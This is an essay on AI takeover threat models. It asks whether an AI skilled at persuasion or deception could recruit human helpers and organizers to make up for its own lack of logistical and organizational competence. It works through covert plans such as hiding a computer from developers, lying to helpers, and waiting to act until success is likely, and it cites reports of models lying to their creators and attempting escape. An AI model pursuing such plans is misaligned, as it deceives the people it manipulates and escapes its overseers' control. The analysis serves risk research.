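# Whether an AI that can persuade, hire or manipulate people needs physical and organizational competence of its own

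## The timing argument and the objection that people can do the work

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which one or more AI systems gain control of the world's main resources and institutions, and people cannot get that control back. Researchers who worry about this mostly have in mind misaligned systems, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. Unless somebody connects such a system to machinery, it can produce only text, images, sound and commands to other software, so anyone describing a takeover has to explain how those outputs lead to control over factories, armies and laws.

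A common answer is that people would do the work. An AI might talk somebody into running an errand, hire a firm, or win the trust of a minister. How good that answer is affects whether the world would see clumsy, failed attempts first and so get a chance to react.

### The timing argument

Some people who expect a warning reason from the order in which AI systems pick up two abilities. Deceptive skill is the ability to make people believe false things, including false things about the AI's own aims. Takeover competence is the ability to gain and keep control of resources and institutions, which includes logistics, hardware and the running of organizations. The timing argument is the claim that AI acquires deceptive skill early and takeover competence late, which leaves a period in which misaligned systems fail visibly. In premises:

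1. Developers train language models on human writing, and human writing is full of deception: confidence tricks, spy stories, court records, office politics, advice on bluffing.
2. The same writing teaches comparatively little about running a seizure of power. Few people have done it, they seldom wrote down the working details, and much of the skill comes from practice with particular people and equipment.
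3. So AI systems become good at deceiving before they become good at taking control.
4. Some misaligned systems will act on their aims in the period between.
5. Those systems will fail, because they lack takeover competence, and at least some of the failures will be visible and traceable to an AI.
6. So people will get warnings before any system can succeed.

The premise about deception seems hard to dispute, but the one about seizing power is weaker. Libraries hold plenty of military history, management textbooks and studies of coups, and the main thing they lack is practice. Developers also train models by trial and error on long tasks, which could build organizational ability that reading alone does not. A gap between the two abilities is therefore plausible, but the argument doesn't establish how long it would last.

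### Warning shots

The failures the argument predicts would be warning shots, meaning visible failures or attacks that people can attribute to an AI and that alert them before a catastrophe. How far takeover competence lags behind deceptive skill affects how many warning shots to expect. If the two arrived together, the first system to make a serious takeover attempt might also be the first to succeed, leaving no earlier failure to learn from. If takeover competence lagged by years, there could be a long run of embezzlements, escapes and failed plots. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who writes about AI, reports that people often respond to worries about deceptive models with a version of this argument, saying that weak models will try and fail many times before any model can do real damage.

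The order in which these abilities appear is not enough to support the timing argument, though. If an AI also learns early to judge its own chances, then a system that deceives well and knows it would lose has good reason to behave and wait. Sailors planning a mutiny similarly keep quiet until enough of the crew is with them, so the captain may see no failed mutiny before the real one, even if discontent has grown slowly for months. If AI systems behave this way, early deceptive skill makes warnings rarer, which is the opposite of what the timing argument concludes. The argument therefore depends on the premise that some systems will act too soon.

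There are decent reasons to accept that premise. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, which summarizes a longer paper on the many separate routes to an AI catastrophe, points out that an AI with rivals has reason to act before its odds are good. If another system may act first, a slim chance of success now can be better than a slimmer one later. An AI that expects its developers to retrain or replace it has a similar reason to hurry. A system might also want something less than world takeover, such as more freedom to act. People often lie, steal and get caught without waiting until they could overthrow a government. So smaller incidents seem likely to count as warnings, but a failed takeover attempt is much less certain.

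People might not heed such warnings. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) think a clear AI disaster would almost have to come from a system much weaker than the ones they fear most, so people could draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist got help from an AI by tricking it past its safeguards, developers might reply that the solution is a smarter AI that is harder to trick. Yudkowsky and Soares also recall that around 2010 people used to say the world would take notice if an AI ever lied to its creators or tried to escape. Models have since done both in laboratory tests, and by their account the response was indifference.

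The term "warning shot" is part of the trouble. Gwern complains that it is circular in practice, because people reserve it for whatever event ends up convincing them. One forum post, *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, explicitly includes the reaction in its definition, counting a warning shot as convincing only if more than half of policy-makers then want to stop AI development. Separating the event from the response is clearer, because an AI's abilities and choices determine whether a visible failure happens, while institutions determine what follows. The timing argument concerns the event, so "alerts" in the definition above should mean only that people notice.

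### The substitution objection

A critic can accept that deceptive skill comes first and still deny that this buys much time. The substitution objection is the reply that influence over people can stand in for takeover competence, so the period of visible failure may be short or absent. It also has a simple form:

1. An AI with deceptive skill, or with some other hold over people, can get people to act for it.
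2. People already have what the AI lacks: bodies, training, working organizations and the right to give orders.
3. Getting people to act is enough to get the result. *(This premise carries the weight.)*
4. So an AI can achieve what takeover competence would achieve, well before it has that competence.

People clearly have physical and organizational competence, since every army and government so far has consisted of people. The claim that an AI can get people to act is empirical, and it requires a bit more than is conceded in the timing argument. Persuasion means changing what someone thinks or does by communicating with them. Deceiving a safety tester only requires changing what the tester thinks, but here the person must also do something that may be tedious, expensive or illegal. Human swindlers get people to do such things every day by phone and email, so the claim is safe for less demanding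 cases.

The objection could fail at the step from action to result. Economists distinguish a substitute, which can replace another input, from a complement, which is worth little without the other input. A charming person who knows nothing about construction can recruit a hundred bricklayers and still not get a hospital. Somebody has to decide what to build and in what order, and notice when the foundations are wrong. If planning and supervision are complements to recruits, a persuasive AI that can't supply them will get little from the people it recruits.

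Recruiting an architect too would help, but the AI must then pick a good one, tell whether the work is going well, and make sure the architect keeps building what the AI wants. It could recruit someone for those jobs as well. The disagreement is largely about whether this regress ends in an ability that AI systems have early or in one that is part of takeover competence.

How much the key premise has to support also depends on what people are meant to supply. In the literature, the objection has three versions. From weakest to strongest, people might supply manual labor for single tasks, skill and organization, or authority over institutions. The founding texts mostly discuss manual labor, and evidence for that version does little to support the stronger ones.

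### Hands for single tasks

Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, imagined an AI that has designed something it cannot make. The AI finds at least one person online who can be "paid, blackmailed, or fooled by the right background story" into receiving parcels and following instructions. *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* reproduces this step. It is a later forum post that collected ideas for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which researches AI risk. A helper is anyone who does something an AI wants done, whether persuaded, paid, deceived or threatened. A person fooled by the background story is an unwitting helper, who does not know that the request comes from an AI or does not know its purpose.

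The philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses the scenario in *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that brought the subject to a wide audience. In the chapter "Cognitive Superpowers", he remarks that finding a gullible internet user and talking them through some simple steps takes only human intelligence. He concludes that one "pliable accomplice" would probably be enough for an AI to finish its secret preparations, after which it could build its own machines.

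This version of the story is the easiest to believe, but it supports the substitution objection least. The helper only replaces the AI's missing body. The AI has already done the science, at a level no human has reached, and in Bostrom's sequence it has become strongly superintelligent and settled on a robust plan before it needs anyone to do physical work. The story is a good reason to think that lacking a body would not stop a superintelligence, but it gives no reason to think that a system that is merely good at lying could skip those earlier steps.

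Holden Karnofsky's well-known comparison in *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined* has the same limit. He asks readers to picture a huge and growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down civilization using only the internet. The comparison assumes the skill, but the timing argument is about AI systems that don't have it yet.

### Skill and organization

In a stronger version of the objection, people supply the know-how. Bostrom lists "social manipulation" among six abilities that would each give an AI great strategic power, along with strategizing, hacking, technology research, economic productivity and improving its own intelligence. With social manipulation, an AI could recruit human support, talk its guards into releasing it, or persuade states and organizations to act as it wants. A comment in *Superintelligence 8*, part of a 2014 online reading group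 on Bostrom's book, argues that an AI with extreme social skill could get human AI researchers to improve it, and that an AI with ordinary social skill and a lot of money probably could too. Here people do make up for the AI's inability to do the research itself.

But when Bostrom gives examples of a starting set from which an AI could acquire all the other abilities, he pairs social manipulation with strategizing. TakeOverBench's *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation*, a page on a site that tracks dangerous AI capabilities, similarly lists "long-horizon planning" alongside communication and social engineering. Long-horizon planning is close to what AI learns late, according to the timing argument. If persuasion also requires such planning, the objection does not remove the gap. It may still narrow the gap a good deal, because an AI that plans a campaign and leaves its execution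 to competent people has less to do than one that does everything itself.

The most quoted argument that an AI could gain power through words comes from Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. In *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), an excerpt published in the magazine Nautilus, Ord rejects the idea that an AI would need robots. He writes that the most damaging people in history were not the strongest, and that Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan used words to convince millions of others to fight for them. He then describes how an AI could copy itself across the internet, steal money, and gain helpers through blackmail, propaganda or payment, until it had roughly the power of a well-resourced criminal underworld.

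The historical examples are strong evidence that power doesn't require physical strength, but they don't show that persuasion can work without organizational competence, which the substitution objection requires. Stalin rose through the party office that controlled appointments, and Genghis Khan rebuilt his army's command structure. Both men moved people with words, but they did it inside organizations they were unusually good at building and running. In Ord's own path, the AI must also "escalate its power again" after the criminal-underworld phase, and several of the ways he suggests, such as inventing new weapons or making itself far more intelligent, require abilities beyond influence.

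*Superintelligence 8* quotes a review of Bostrom's book by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who more broadly questions the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. The same doubt applies to a large gain in persuasiveness.

### Authority over institutions

In the most ambitious version of the objection, the AI's helpers can commit an institution to a decision, whether the AI wins over the institution's leaders or works through a human proxy. Sotala describes an AI that officially only advises a corporation. Its advice has never been wrong, and nobody wants to risk their job by going against it. The executives keep formal authority, which is the right to decide, but the AI has real authority, which is effective control over the decision, even though it hasn't escaped.

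Sotala also matters to this history because he drops the assumption of superintelligence. He asks about an AI that has only the abilities necessary for a takeover, and he names social manipulation as one candidate "crucial capability", along with cyberwarfare and biological warfare. This makes his paper the closest early precursor of the substitution objection. He acknowledges that he has no full list of such capabilities, and that the level an AI would need depends heavily on the defences it meets. *Online Influence Campaigns* (2025), a survey of how such campaigns work, borrows his point that manipulating a few people could be catastrophic if they hold positions of power.

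One of Sotala's examples supports this version but also shows its limits. Whoever is authorized to use a nuclear arsenal could start a world war without superhuman intelligence, but starting a war wouldn't give them control. Sotala distinguishes a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to dominate the world completely, from a "major" one, which is enough to cause a catastrophe with ten million or more deaths. An AI using borrowed authority could plausibly gain a major advantage long before a decisive one. A commenter on *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* similarly points out that Stuxnet, the computer worm that reportedly ruined a fifth of Iran's nuclear centrifuges, did great damage but didn't enable its makers to run the Iranian programme. Another commenter doubts that an AI chief executive would fully control a company, since it could negotiate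 a merger but couldn't hire scientists and tell them to start making nerve gas, which would exceed the role's authority.

More recent work has not settled any of this. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) still lists as an open research question whether anyone could win a decisive strategic advantage through "super-persuasion" instead of attacks or economic strength. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, argues that the most radical forms of human disempowerment would require extremely strong AI power, and he considers the case for expecting that much power speculative. If he is right, the authority version is the furthest from succeeding, although even a partial success could be terrible.

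### Four means of influence

What people supply is one question, and how an AI gets them to supply it is another. There are four basic means.

- **Reasons.** The AI gives a person honest grounds for acting, and the person agrees.
- **Deception.** The AI gets a person to act on a false belief, about who is asking, for example, or what the task is for.
- **Payment.** The person does the task for money or some other benefit and needs no view about its purpose.
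- **Threats.** The AI makes refusal costly, as a blackmailer does.

Manipulation, a word that writers on AI risk use loosely, means influencing people by deceiving them or exploiting their weaknesses rather than by giving them reasons. Flattering a lonely person into compliance is manipulation even if the flatterer never lies.

Yudkowsky's phrase about the person who is paid, blackmailed or fooled leaves out the person who is persuaded by reasons, which may be a mistake. Sotala lists ethical and philosophical conviction among the motives that could lead an AI's creators to free it. Someone who sincerely believes an AI deserves its freedom might do more for it, and for longer, than someone who is helping it for fifty dollars.

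The distinction also limits the concession in the timing argument, because early deceptive skill directly provides only one of these means. Payment requires money. Ord's imagined AI gets it by hacking bank accounts, but an AI agent (a system that takes actions with software tools over many steps) could also hire people with funds from its owner. Threats require damaging information or a real ability to do harm, and they give the target a reason to call the police. Deception requires fewer resources, and it can also prevent some of the warnings expected under the timing argument. If a plan that relied on an unwitting helper fails, the police or the helper's employer may mistake it for an ordinary scam and never trace it to an AI.

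## What must go right between recruiting a person and getting a result

Suppose an AI has persuaded someone to help it set up a computer of its own in a rented office that its developers don't know about. A good deal still has to go right before that computer is running. The substitution objection depends on how much of the remaining work the helper can take over from the AI.

### From agreement to result

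Getting a result through another person takes roughly seven steps.

1. Reach a person. The AI needs an account, a phone line or some other channel, and some idea of whom to contact. Persuasiveness is of little use until somebody reads the message.
2. Win agreement. Persuasion does its main work here, although money or a threat can also do it.
3. Specify the task. The AI must tell the helper which computer to buy, how to connect it and what to tell the landlord. A good persuader may also explain things well, but only if it knows what the job requires.
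4. Get the task done. Persuasion can make a helper keener, and keen people give up less easily. It can't make someone who has never set up a network good at it.
5. Check the work. Helpers may report success because they are mistaken, or because they want the money. Those who trust the AI may admit mistakes sooner, but somebody still has to know what a correct installation looks like.
6. Join the task to other tasks. The lease must start before the computer arrives, and the wiring must be able to carry the load. Charm may settle a quarrel between two helpers, but it won't put the jobs in the right order.
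7. Stay unexposed. Nobody involved can go to the police or the developers before the plan is complete. Persuasion can calm a suspicious helper, though every approach to a new person also creates someone who might talk.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for how AI should hand work to people and other AI systems, describes much the same labor. The delegator breaks a project into parts, matches each part to someone able to do it, agrees on terms, monitors progress, verifies the outcome and reassigns work that goes wrong. Little of this is persuasion, apart from some negotiation over terms. The proposal is meant for lawful work, so its steps don't include secrecy.

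An AI can't buy the whole sequence ready-made, either. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, found no system that specified a general way to recruit, pay, prioritize and verify arbitrary human work. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an AI agent that hires people gains all of a person's physical capabilities, such as driving, moving objects and dealing with others face to face. That seems right about the fourth step and may be enough for one errand, but a plan with several parts also needs the steps before and after it.

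### Substitutes and complements

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with the constant elasticity of substitution function, or CES:

Y = (aP^r + (1 − a)C^r)^(1/r)

Here Y is the result the AI gets, P is its persuasion and C is its own competence at everything else. The helpers' knowledge counts as part of P, because the AI gets it through persuasion. The weight a sets how much persuasion matters relative to competence, and r sets how easily one can replace the other.

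At r = 1 the two are perfect substitutes, and Y is a weighted average of them. As r approaches 0, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, which multiplies the inputs. As r falls toward minus infinity, the scarcer input alone determines the result, just as a shortage of left shoes limits the number of pairs however many right shoes there are.

An AI that is very persuasive but barely competent might have P = 9, C = 1 and a = 0.5. The units are invented, but they show how much depends on r.

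| How the inputs combine | r | Result | Result if persuasion doubles | Result if competence doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | 1 | 5 | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| Cobb-Douglas | near 0 | 3 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Fairly strong complements | −1 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| Scarcer input sets the limit | toward −∞ | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If persuasion can fully replace competence, this AI's result is five times what it would be if competence set the limit. Further gains in persuasion raise the result a lot in the top row but not at all in the bottom row. At r = −1, no amount of persuasion can lift the result above 2 while competence stays at 1.

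An AI with no competence (C = 0) achieves nothing if r is zero or below, no matter how many willing people it has. If r is positive, it can achieve something through persuasion alone. The substitution objection depends on the premise that getting people to act is enough, which amounts to claiming that r is well above zero.

A single value of r is a crude description, though. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects economic growth, uses one fixed parameter of this kind for human and AI labor, but its documentation acknowledges that the real patterns are probably much richer and change over time. The value probably also depends on the job. An adult who agrees to collect a parcel needs hardly any help from the AI, so persuasion is nearly enough. Twenty adults who have each agreed to do one piece of something they don't understand need much more help.

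### A plan of twenty tasks

The space shuttle Challenger had thousands of components, and it exploded because cold weather at launch made one type, the O-rings, malfunction. Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993) models production in which a mistake at any task can ruin the whole product. The model multiplies the quality of the work at each task instead of adding it, so two mediocre chefs can't replace one good one. In Kremer's example, halving the quality of work in two tasks, machine maintenance and accounting, cuts output by 75%.

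If an AI's plan has twenty tasks that must all succeed, and each helper succeeds 80% of the time, the plan has about a 1% chance of working (0.8^20). For an even chance, each task would have to succeed almost 97% of the time.

Checking the work makes the plan much more likely to succeed. Suppose somebody catches 90% of the failures and has each of those tasks redone once, again with an 80% chance of success. A task can then succeed at the first attempt (0.8) or fail, get caught and succeed at the second (0.2 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.144). That gives each task a 94.4% chance of success and the whole plan about 32%. If the checker catches only half the failures, the plan's chance drops to about 8%. With a 90% catch rate and as many retries as necessary, it rises to about 61%, and the remaining risk comes entirely from failures nobody notices.

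Better persuasion helps much less here. If the AI has to write to 100 people to find one willing helper, and better persuasion cuts that to ten, recruiting twenty helpers takes 200 messages instead of 2,000. This saves effort and leaves fewer strangers who might report something odd, but a plan without checking still works only 1% of the time.

The exception is that a more persuasive AI might attract better people. Helpers who succeed 95% of the time would give the unchecked plan about a 36% chance of success. The AI would benefit only if it knew which people those were.

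### When the assumptions fail

These figures, like Kremer's model, assume that tasks fail independently. Failures often share a cause, such as a wrong address the AI sent to everybody. In the extreme case, all twenty tasks succeed or fail together, and the plan works 80% of the time rather than 1%. But retrying doesn't help when the cause is shared, because a second helper with the same wrong address fails too. Tomašev and colleagues worry about such correlated failures when many delegators rely on the same few types of worker. An AI that writes every instruction itself seems just as exposed to them.

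The success rate might also change over time. Helpers learn, and the AI might too, but a frozen bank account or a nervous helper can make every later task harder. The order of the workers matters as well. In a version of Kremer's model where workers act in sequence and can spot earlier mistakes, the best workers should go last, because a late error destroys the most finished work. Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt painted the face and hands if their work was acceptable. An AI could copy this arrangement if it knew which of its helpers was the most skilled.

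Some plans can tolerate individual failures. If two people each go to collect the same part and only one needs to succeed, the task succeeds 96% of the time, and a plan made up entirely of such pairs works about 44% of the time. Duplicating tasks suits errands better than design work, where somebody has to choose between conflicting drawings.

An AI could also run many whole plans at once. With sixty independent attempts at the original 1% plan, it would have a roughly even chance of at least one success. But it would need 1,200 helpers, and nearly all of the attempts would fail, producing the visible failures expected under the timing argument.

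The number of tasks in a plan depends partly on how they are counted. Kremer notes that a waiter's job could count as one task with a quality of 0.97 or as three with about 0.99 each, so "twenty tasks" means little without the success rate for each task. Shorter plans are still safer. Three tasks with an 80% chance of success each will all succeed about half the time. In Kremer's model, firms with less skilled workers choose simpler products for this reason. An AI with unreliable helpers has the same reason to stick to simple schemes, so it might manage a fraud long before it could manage a takeover.

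### Recruiting an organizer

All of this assumes that the AI does the planning and checking. It could instead recruit somebody who is good at both. One commenter on *Slightly super persuasion will do*, a forum post on persuasive AI, mentions finding a charismatic person and convincing them to help as a shortcut. Another imagines a likeable but not necessarily smart AI that gets several talented people attached to it. People like that would work out what the project needed, hire others, and notice when something went wrong, all without waiting for detailed instructions.

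This is a much better argument than the one about errands. It amounts to claiming that r is close to 1, because one successful act of persuasion could bring in the specifying, checking and joining all at once. Tomašev and colleagues allow for this in lawful work, where a delegator can delegate "the act of delegation itself".

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a series of interdependent steps that a firm divides between people and AI. It finds that a firm can benefit from giving AI a step that people do better, if AI also does the steps next to it. This offers some indirect support for an AI handing one organizer a whole run of connected steps, even if the AI could do some of them better itself.

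Suppose a competent organizer raises the twenty-task plan's chance of success to 32%, while an incompetent one leaves it at 1%. If one candidate in ten is competent and the AI chooses at random, the plan has about a 4% chance of success. If the AI chooses a competent organizer half the time, the chance is about 16%. Even recruiting an organizer at random is therefore better than having none, and most of the remaining gap depends on how well the AI chooses.

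Principal-agent theory is the part of economics about getting other people to act on one's behalf. The principal delegates work to an "agent", meaning the helper who does it and who has private knowledge and interests of their own. *Task delegation from AI to humans* (Guggenberger, Lämmermann and colleagues, 2023) applies the theory with an AI as the principal, drawing on 19 earlier papers and interviews with 13 experts. It starts from two standard problems, hidden information and hidden action. Hidden information means that, before any agreement, the principal has difficulty knowing whether someone has the right skills. Hidden action means that the person may afterward serve their own interest instead of the principal's. The usual remedies are to screen candidates, monitor the work and pay for outcomes.

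Principal-agent theory is more useful for identifying problems than for measuring them. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI*, an essay co-written by Tom Davidson about the reverse case, in which AI works for people, warns that the models are brittle and that small changes in assumptions can alter their conclusions. Most of the models also assume that a court will enforce the contract. They rarely consider a principal who is less capable than the person it hires, which is the position of an AI that needs an organizer to make up for its own weakness. An extensive search found only two papers in which the principal's reasoning was more limited than the agent's.

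### Telling good organizers from bad

*When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth* points out that Jeff Bezos can't buy a cure for cancer. Even if someone knew how to turn a billion dollars into a cure within five years, Bezos could not tell that person from the thousands who wrongly claim to know. An AI that could persuade anyone would have the same problem, because it would still have to decide whom to persuade.

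*Do not hand off what you cannot pick up*, a memo from Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, tells staff to delegate only tasks they could do themselves, at least slowly and badly, with few exceptions. Some commenters object that judging work and doing it are separate skills, and that specialization would be impossible if everyone followed the rule. Another commenter, who defends the rule and has seen it work in companies of 100 people, roughly estimates that reliably hiring people at the 90th percentile of a skill takes someone at about the 75th percentile, while avoiding total charlatans takes only someone at the 25th.

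Those numbers come from experience rather than data, but if they are roughly right, they support the substitution objection. Language models know a fair amount about nearly every trade, so an AI could plausibly screen out a fake electrician or accountant without being able to run a project itself.

Hiring someone to organize a seizure of power is harder than hiring a surgeon. People who know nothing about surgery can find good surgeons because licensing boards and hospitals screen them. No such body screens people for their ability to help an AI take over an institution. Few candidates have a record to inspect, and asking for references would reveal the plan. The AI could rely on existing screening for the parts of the plan that look lawful, but it would have to judge candidates for the other parts itself.

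### Judging the work

An AI can check some results without understanding how the helper got them. If the computer in the rented office responds over the network, somebody has connected it. Tomašev and colleagues would make delegated results checkable like this. If a task takes too many resources to verify or is too subjective, they would split it into smaller pieces until each has a definite test. They also describe AI systems in which a "manager" component learns to set goals for a "worker" component without learning to perform the worker's actions, so a manager needn't be able to do everything it delegates.

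But a software manager of this sort learns from repeated trials with clear feedback, whereas a secret plan may allow only one attempt. Splitting a project into testable pieces is also a large part of planning, so an AI that can do it already has some of the competence it was trying to get from other people. Some results are also hard to split this way, since no simple test shows whether an official's promise is sincere or whether the organizer has mentioned the project to a friend.

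Guggenberger and colleagues found that AI systems often lack information that the people in a situation have, partly because nobody has digitized that information. An AI can ask people to fill the gaps, but the easiest person to ask about its organizer's performance is the organizer, who may not report it accurately.

### Keeping the organizer's aims in line

Competent people also have their own plans. Bengt Holmström, who shared the 2016 Nobel prize in economics, worked out how an owner should pay a chief executive whose actions the owner can't observe in detail. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2016), his informativeness principle specifies how to link pay to relevant information about performance. An AI could follow this advice by paying people only once the computer is online.

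However, pay also redirects effort. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* describes a 1991 paper by Holmström and Paul Milgrom showing that a contract shifts incentives between parts of a job. If the AI pays for speed and a working machine, an organizer has reason to skimp on whatever the AI can't see. In a covert project, that probably includes how carefully the organizer keeps the work secret, and the AI may not learn of a lapse until the police have also discovered it.

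An organizer also gains leverage over the AI. The Lightcone memo describes people who notice that a project can't proceed without them and then keep others from learning what they know, as well as teams that work mainly to preserve themselves. An organizer who holds the lease, the bank account and the helpers' phone numbers could raise the price or take over the operation. An AI in hiding can't sue, as an ordinary employer could, and can't advertise widely for a replacement. Paying in small installments gives the organizer a reason to continue, but only until somebody offers more for turning the AI in. The essay on the principal-agent literature suggests that the murder of kings and national leaders by their own guards may be a closer parallel to AI risk than the usual economic models.

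People often accept direction from an AI in less fraught settings. *Human-AI Collaboration* (Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 196 participants, none of whom had anything to gain by betraying the AI. They performed better and were more satisfied when it delegated work to them, whether or not they knew it was doing so.

Persuasion may help most with loyalty. Someone who loves the AI or sincerely believes in its cause needs less monitoring and is harder to bribe, so persuasion can replace part of a manager's job. But devotion doesn't make people competent, and devotees may act on their own idea of what the AI needs. If the AI won them over by lying about its aims, they are loyal to the aims it described, and a capable organizer is well placed to notice when the project stops serving those aims.

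The AI could avoid that risk by giving the organizer a cover story. A building firm can plan, build and check a data center without knowing who will use it or why. But the organizer can't plan for a purpose they don't know about, so the AI must still work out for itself how the data center will bring it closer to power. Telling the organizer the real purpose would let them plan that part too, but would also give them enough information to report it to the police.

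## How far AI conversation changes what people think and do

Researchers have often tested how persuasive chatbots are, but nearly always with smaller requests than renting an office and looking after a hidden computer. Typically a chatbot argues with a volunteer about politics for about ten minutes, and in a few studies the researchers then ask the volunteer to sign a petition or give to a charity. They never ask anyone to keep a dangerous secret, break the law or work for weeks. There is therefore good evidence on whether chatbots can change opinions, decent evidence on whether they can get people to do small favors, and none on whether they can get the kind of help the substitution objection requires.

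### Changing opinions

In the standard design, a participant rates their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chats by text with a persuader, and rates it again. A control group either has no chat or chats about something harmless. The persuasive effect is the difference, in points, between the two groups' final ratings.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured how much conversations with AI changed political opinions, using 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The average version of the AI moved opinions by 9.4 points. They estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move them by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. A conversation with GPT-4o was also 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the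 same model. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one, but the British study is much larger, so its result seems more reliable.

Loyalties to presidential candidates are harder to change. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), chatbots argued for one of the two leading candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that over 2,300 people took part in the American experiment, in chats of about six minutes. Their preferences shifted by almost 4 points in one direction and 2.3 in the other. Scientific American quotes David Rand, a senior author, calling this "not a huge effect", though it is bigger than that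 of campaign advertisements. The effects in Canada and Poland were larger. Canadians who had talked to a chatbot favoring Mark Carney were 8.4 points more likely to say they would vote for him than those whose chatbot favored his rival. According to Nature Asia (2025), all participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, whereas an AI recruiting unwitting helpers would not tell them.

Early AI systems were roughly as persuasive as people. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarizes a meta-analysis of 121 experiments that found no difference between AI and human communicators in their influence on attitudes or actual behavior. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) later found that results varied widely, largely depending on the context.

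Newer models have outperformed people at persuasion, at least in text. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with several groups of people, offering prizes of up to £1,000. Randomly chosen members of the public, who were offered only a small bonus, moved opinions by 4.7 points. The winners of a persuasion tournament moved them by 7.2 points, elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3, and the AI systems by about 13. After eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, 43 of the debaters reached 9.7 points. Among people who were initially opposed, 48% came to agree with the AI's position, compared with 24–34% for the human groups.

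### What makes the AI persuasive

Most of the advantage seems to come from the amount of information. In the 707-issue study, Hackenburg and colleagues told the models to use one of eight strategies, and supplying facts and evidence worked best. Models told to do this were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques that human campaigners favor, appealing to the listener's own moral values and "deep canvassing", did worse than that basic instruction. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points.

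The contest with debaters supports this explanation. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to the debaters' speed and length, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. This doesn't quite prove that the claims made the AI more persuasive, because slower and shorter replies also left people feeling less understood. But ratings fell most for how much people felt they had learned and how strong they found the arguments.

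Larger models were only slightly more persuasive in the 707-issue study, where ten times as much computing power in training went with a gain of about 1.6 points. Post-training, the later stage in which developers shape how a finished model responds, could matter more, since two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in post-training were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of a dozen or more possible replies would shift opinion most. Using it to choose replies raised a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o, a leading commercial system. This fits the timing argument's premise that skill at influencing people comes early, because nobody would expect a model as small as Llama 3.1 8B to run a covert logistics operation.

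Personalization added surprisingly little. Giving the AI a participant's views, age, politics and other details raised its effect by 0.43 points on average. An earlier study, *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found more support for personalization. People rated messages that matched their political ideology as more persuasive and said they would donate more. The later measurements are more informative, because a message that people rate as persuasive may not change their minds. But they don't cover an AI that has read someone's private messages for a year and would know much more about that person.

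Accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. Across the 707-issue study, fact-checking rated 81% of the AI's claims as accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to fill its arguments with information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive conditions, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate. The false claims look more like a by-product of the persuasion than its cause, since telling one model to make up information produced more of them but no significant gain in persuasion. In the contest with debaters, participants were almost completely unable to tell which persuaders made more false claims.

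So an AI can be very persuasive without being an especially skilled liar, and skill at lying adds less than the timing argument's focus on deception might suggest. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) report similar evidence in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study. They gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal and, in one condition, also told it to use manipulative tactics such as stirring up fear or guilt. It used those tactics in 30.3% of its replies on public policy with that instruction and 8.8% without it. In most comparisons the extra manipulation made no significant difference to the outcome, and appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success.

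### From opinion to action

Getting people to act is closer to what an AI would need from a helper, and a handful of studies measured it.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website, enter a name and email address, and agree to receive updates. The conversations with the AI lasted about seven minutes.

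The debater project also had a fundraising round, in which an AI competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control group that talked about something else, the AI increased donations by more than three times as much as the canvassers did.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a free e-book from a catalog. The researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the catalog as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search engine, and others used a chatbot instructed to push the sponsored titles. Afterward, each participant could swap the book for a dollar.

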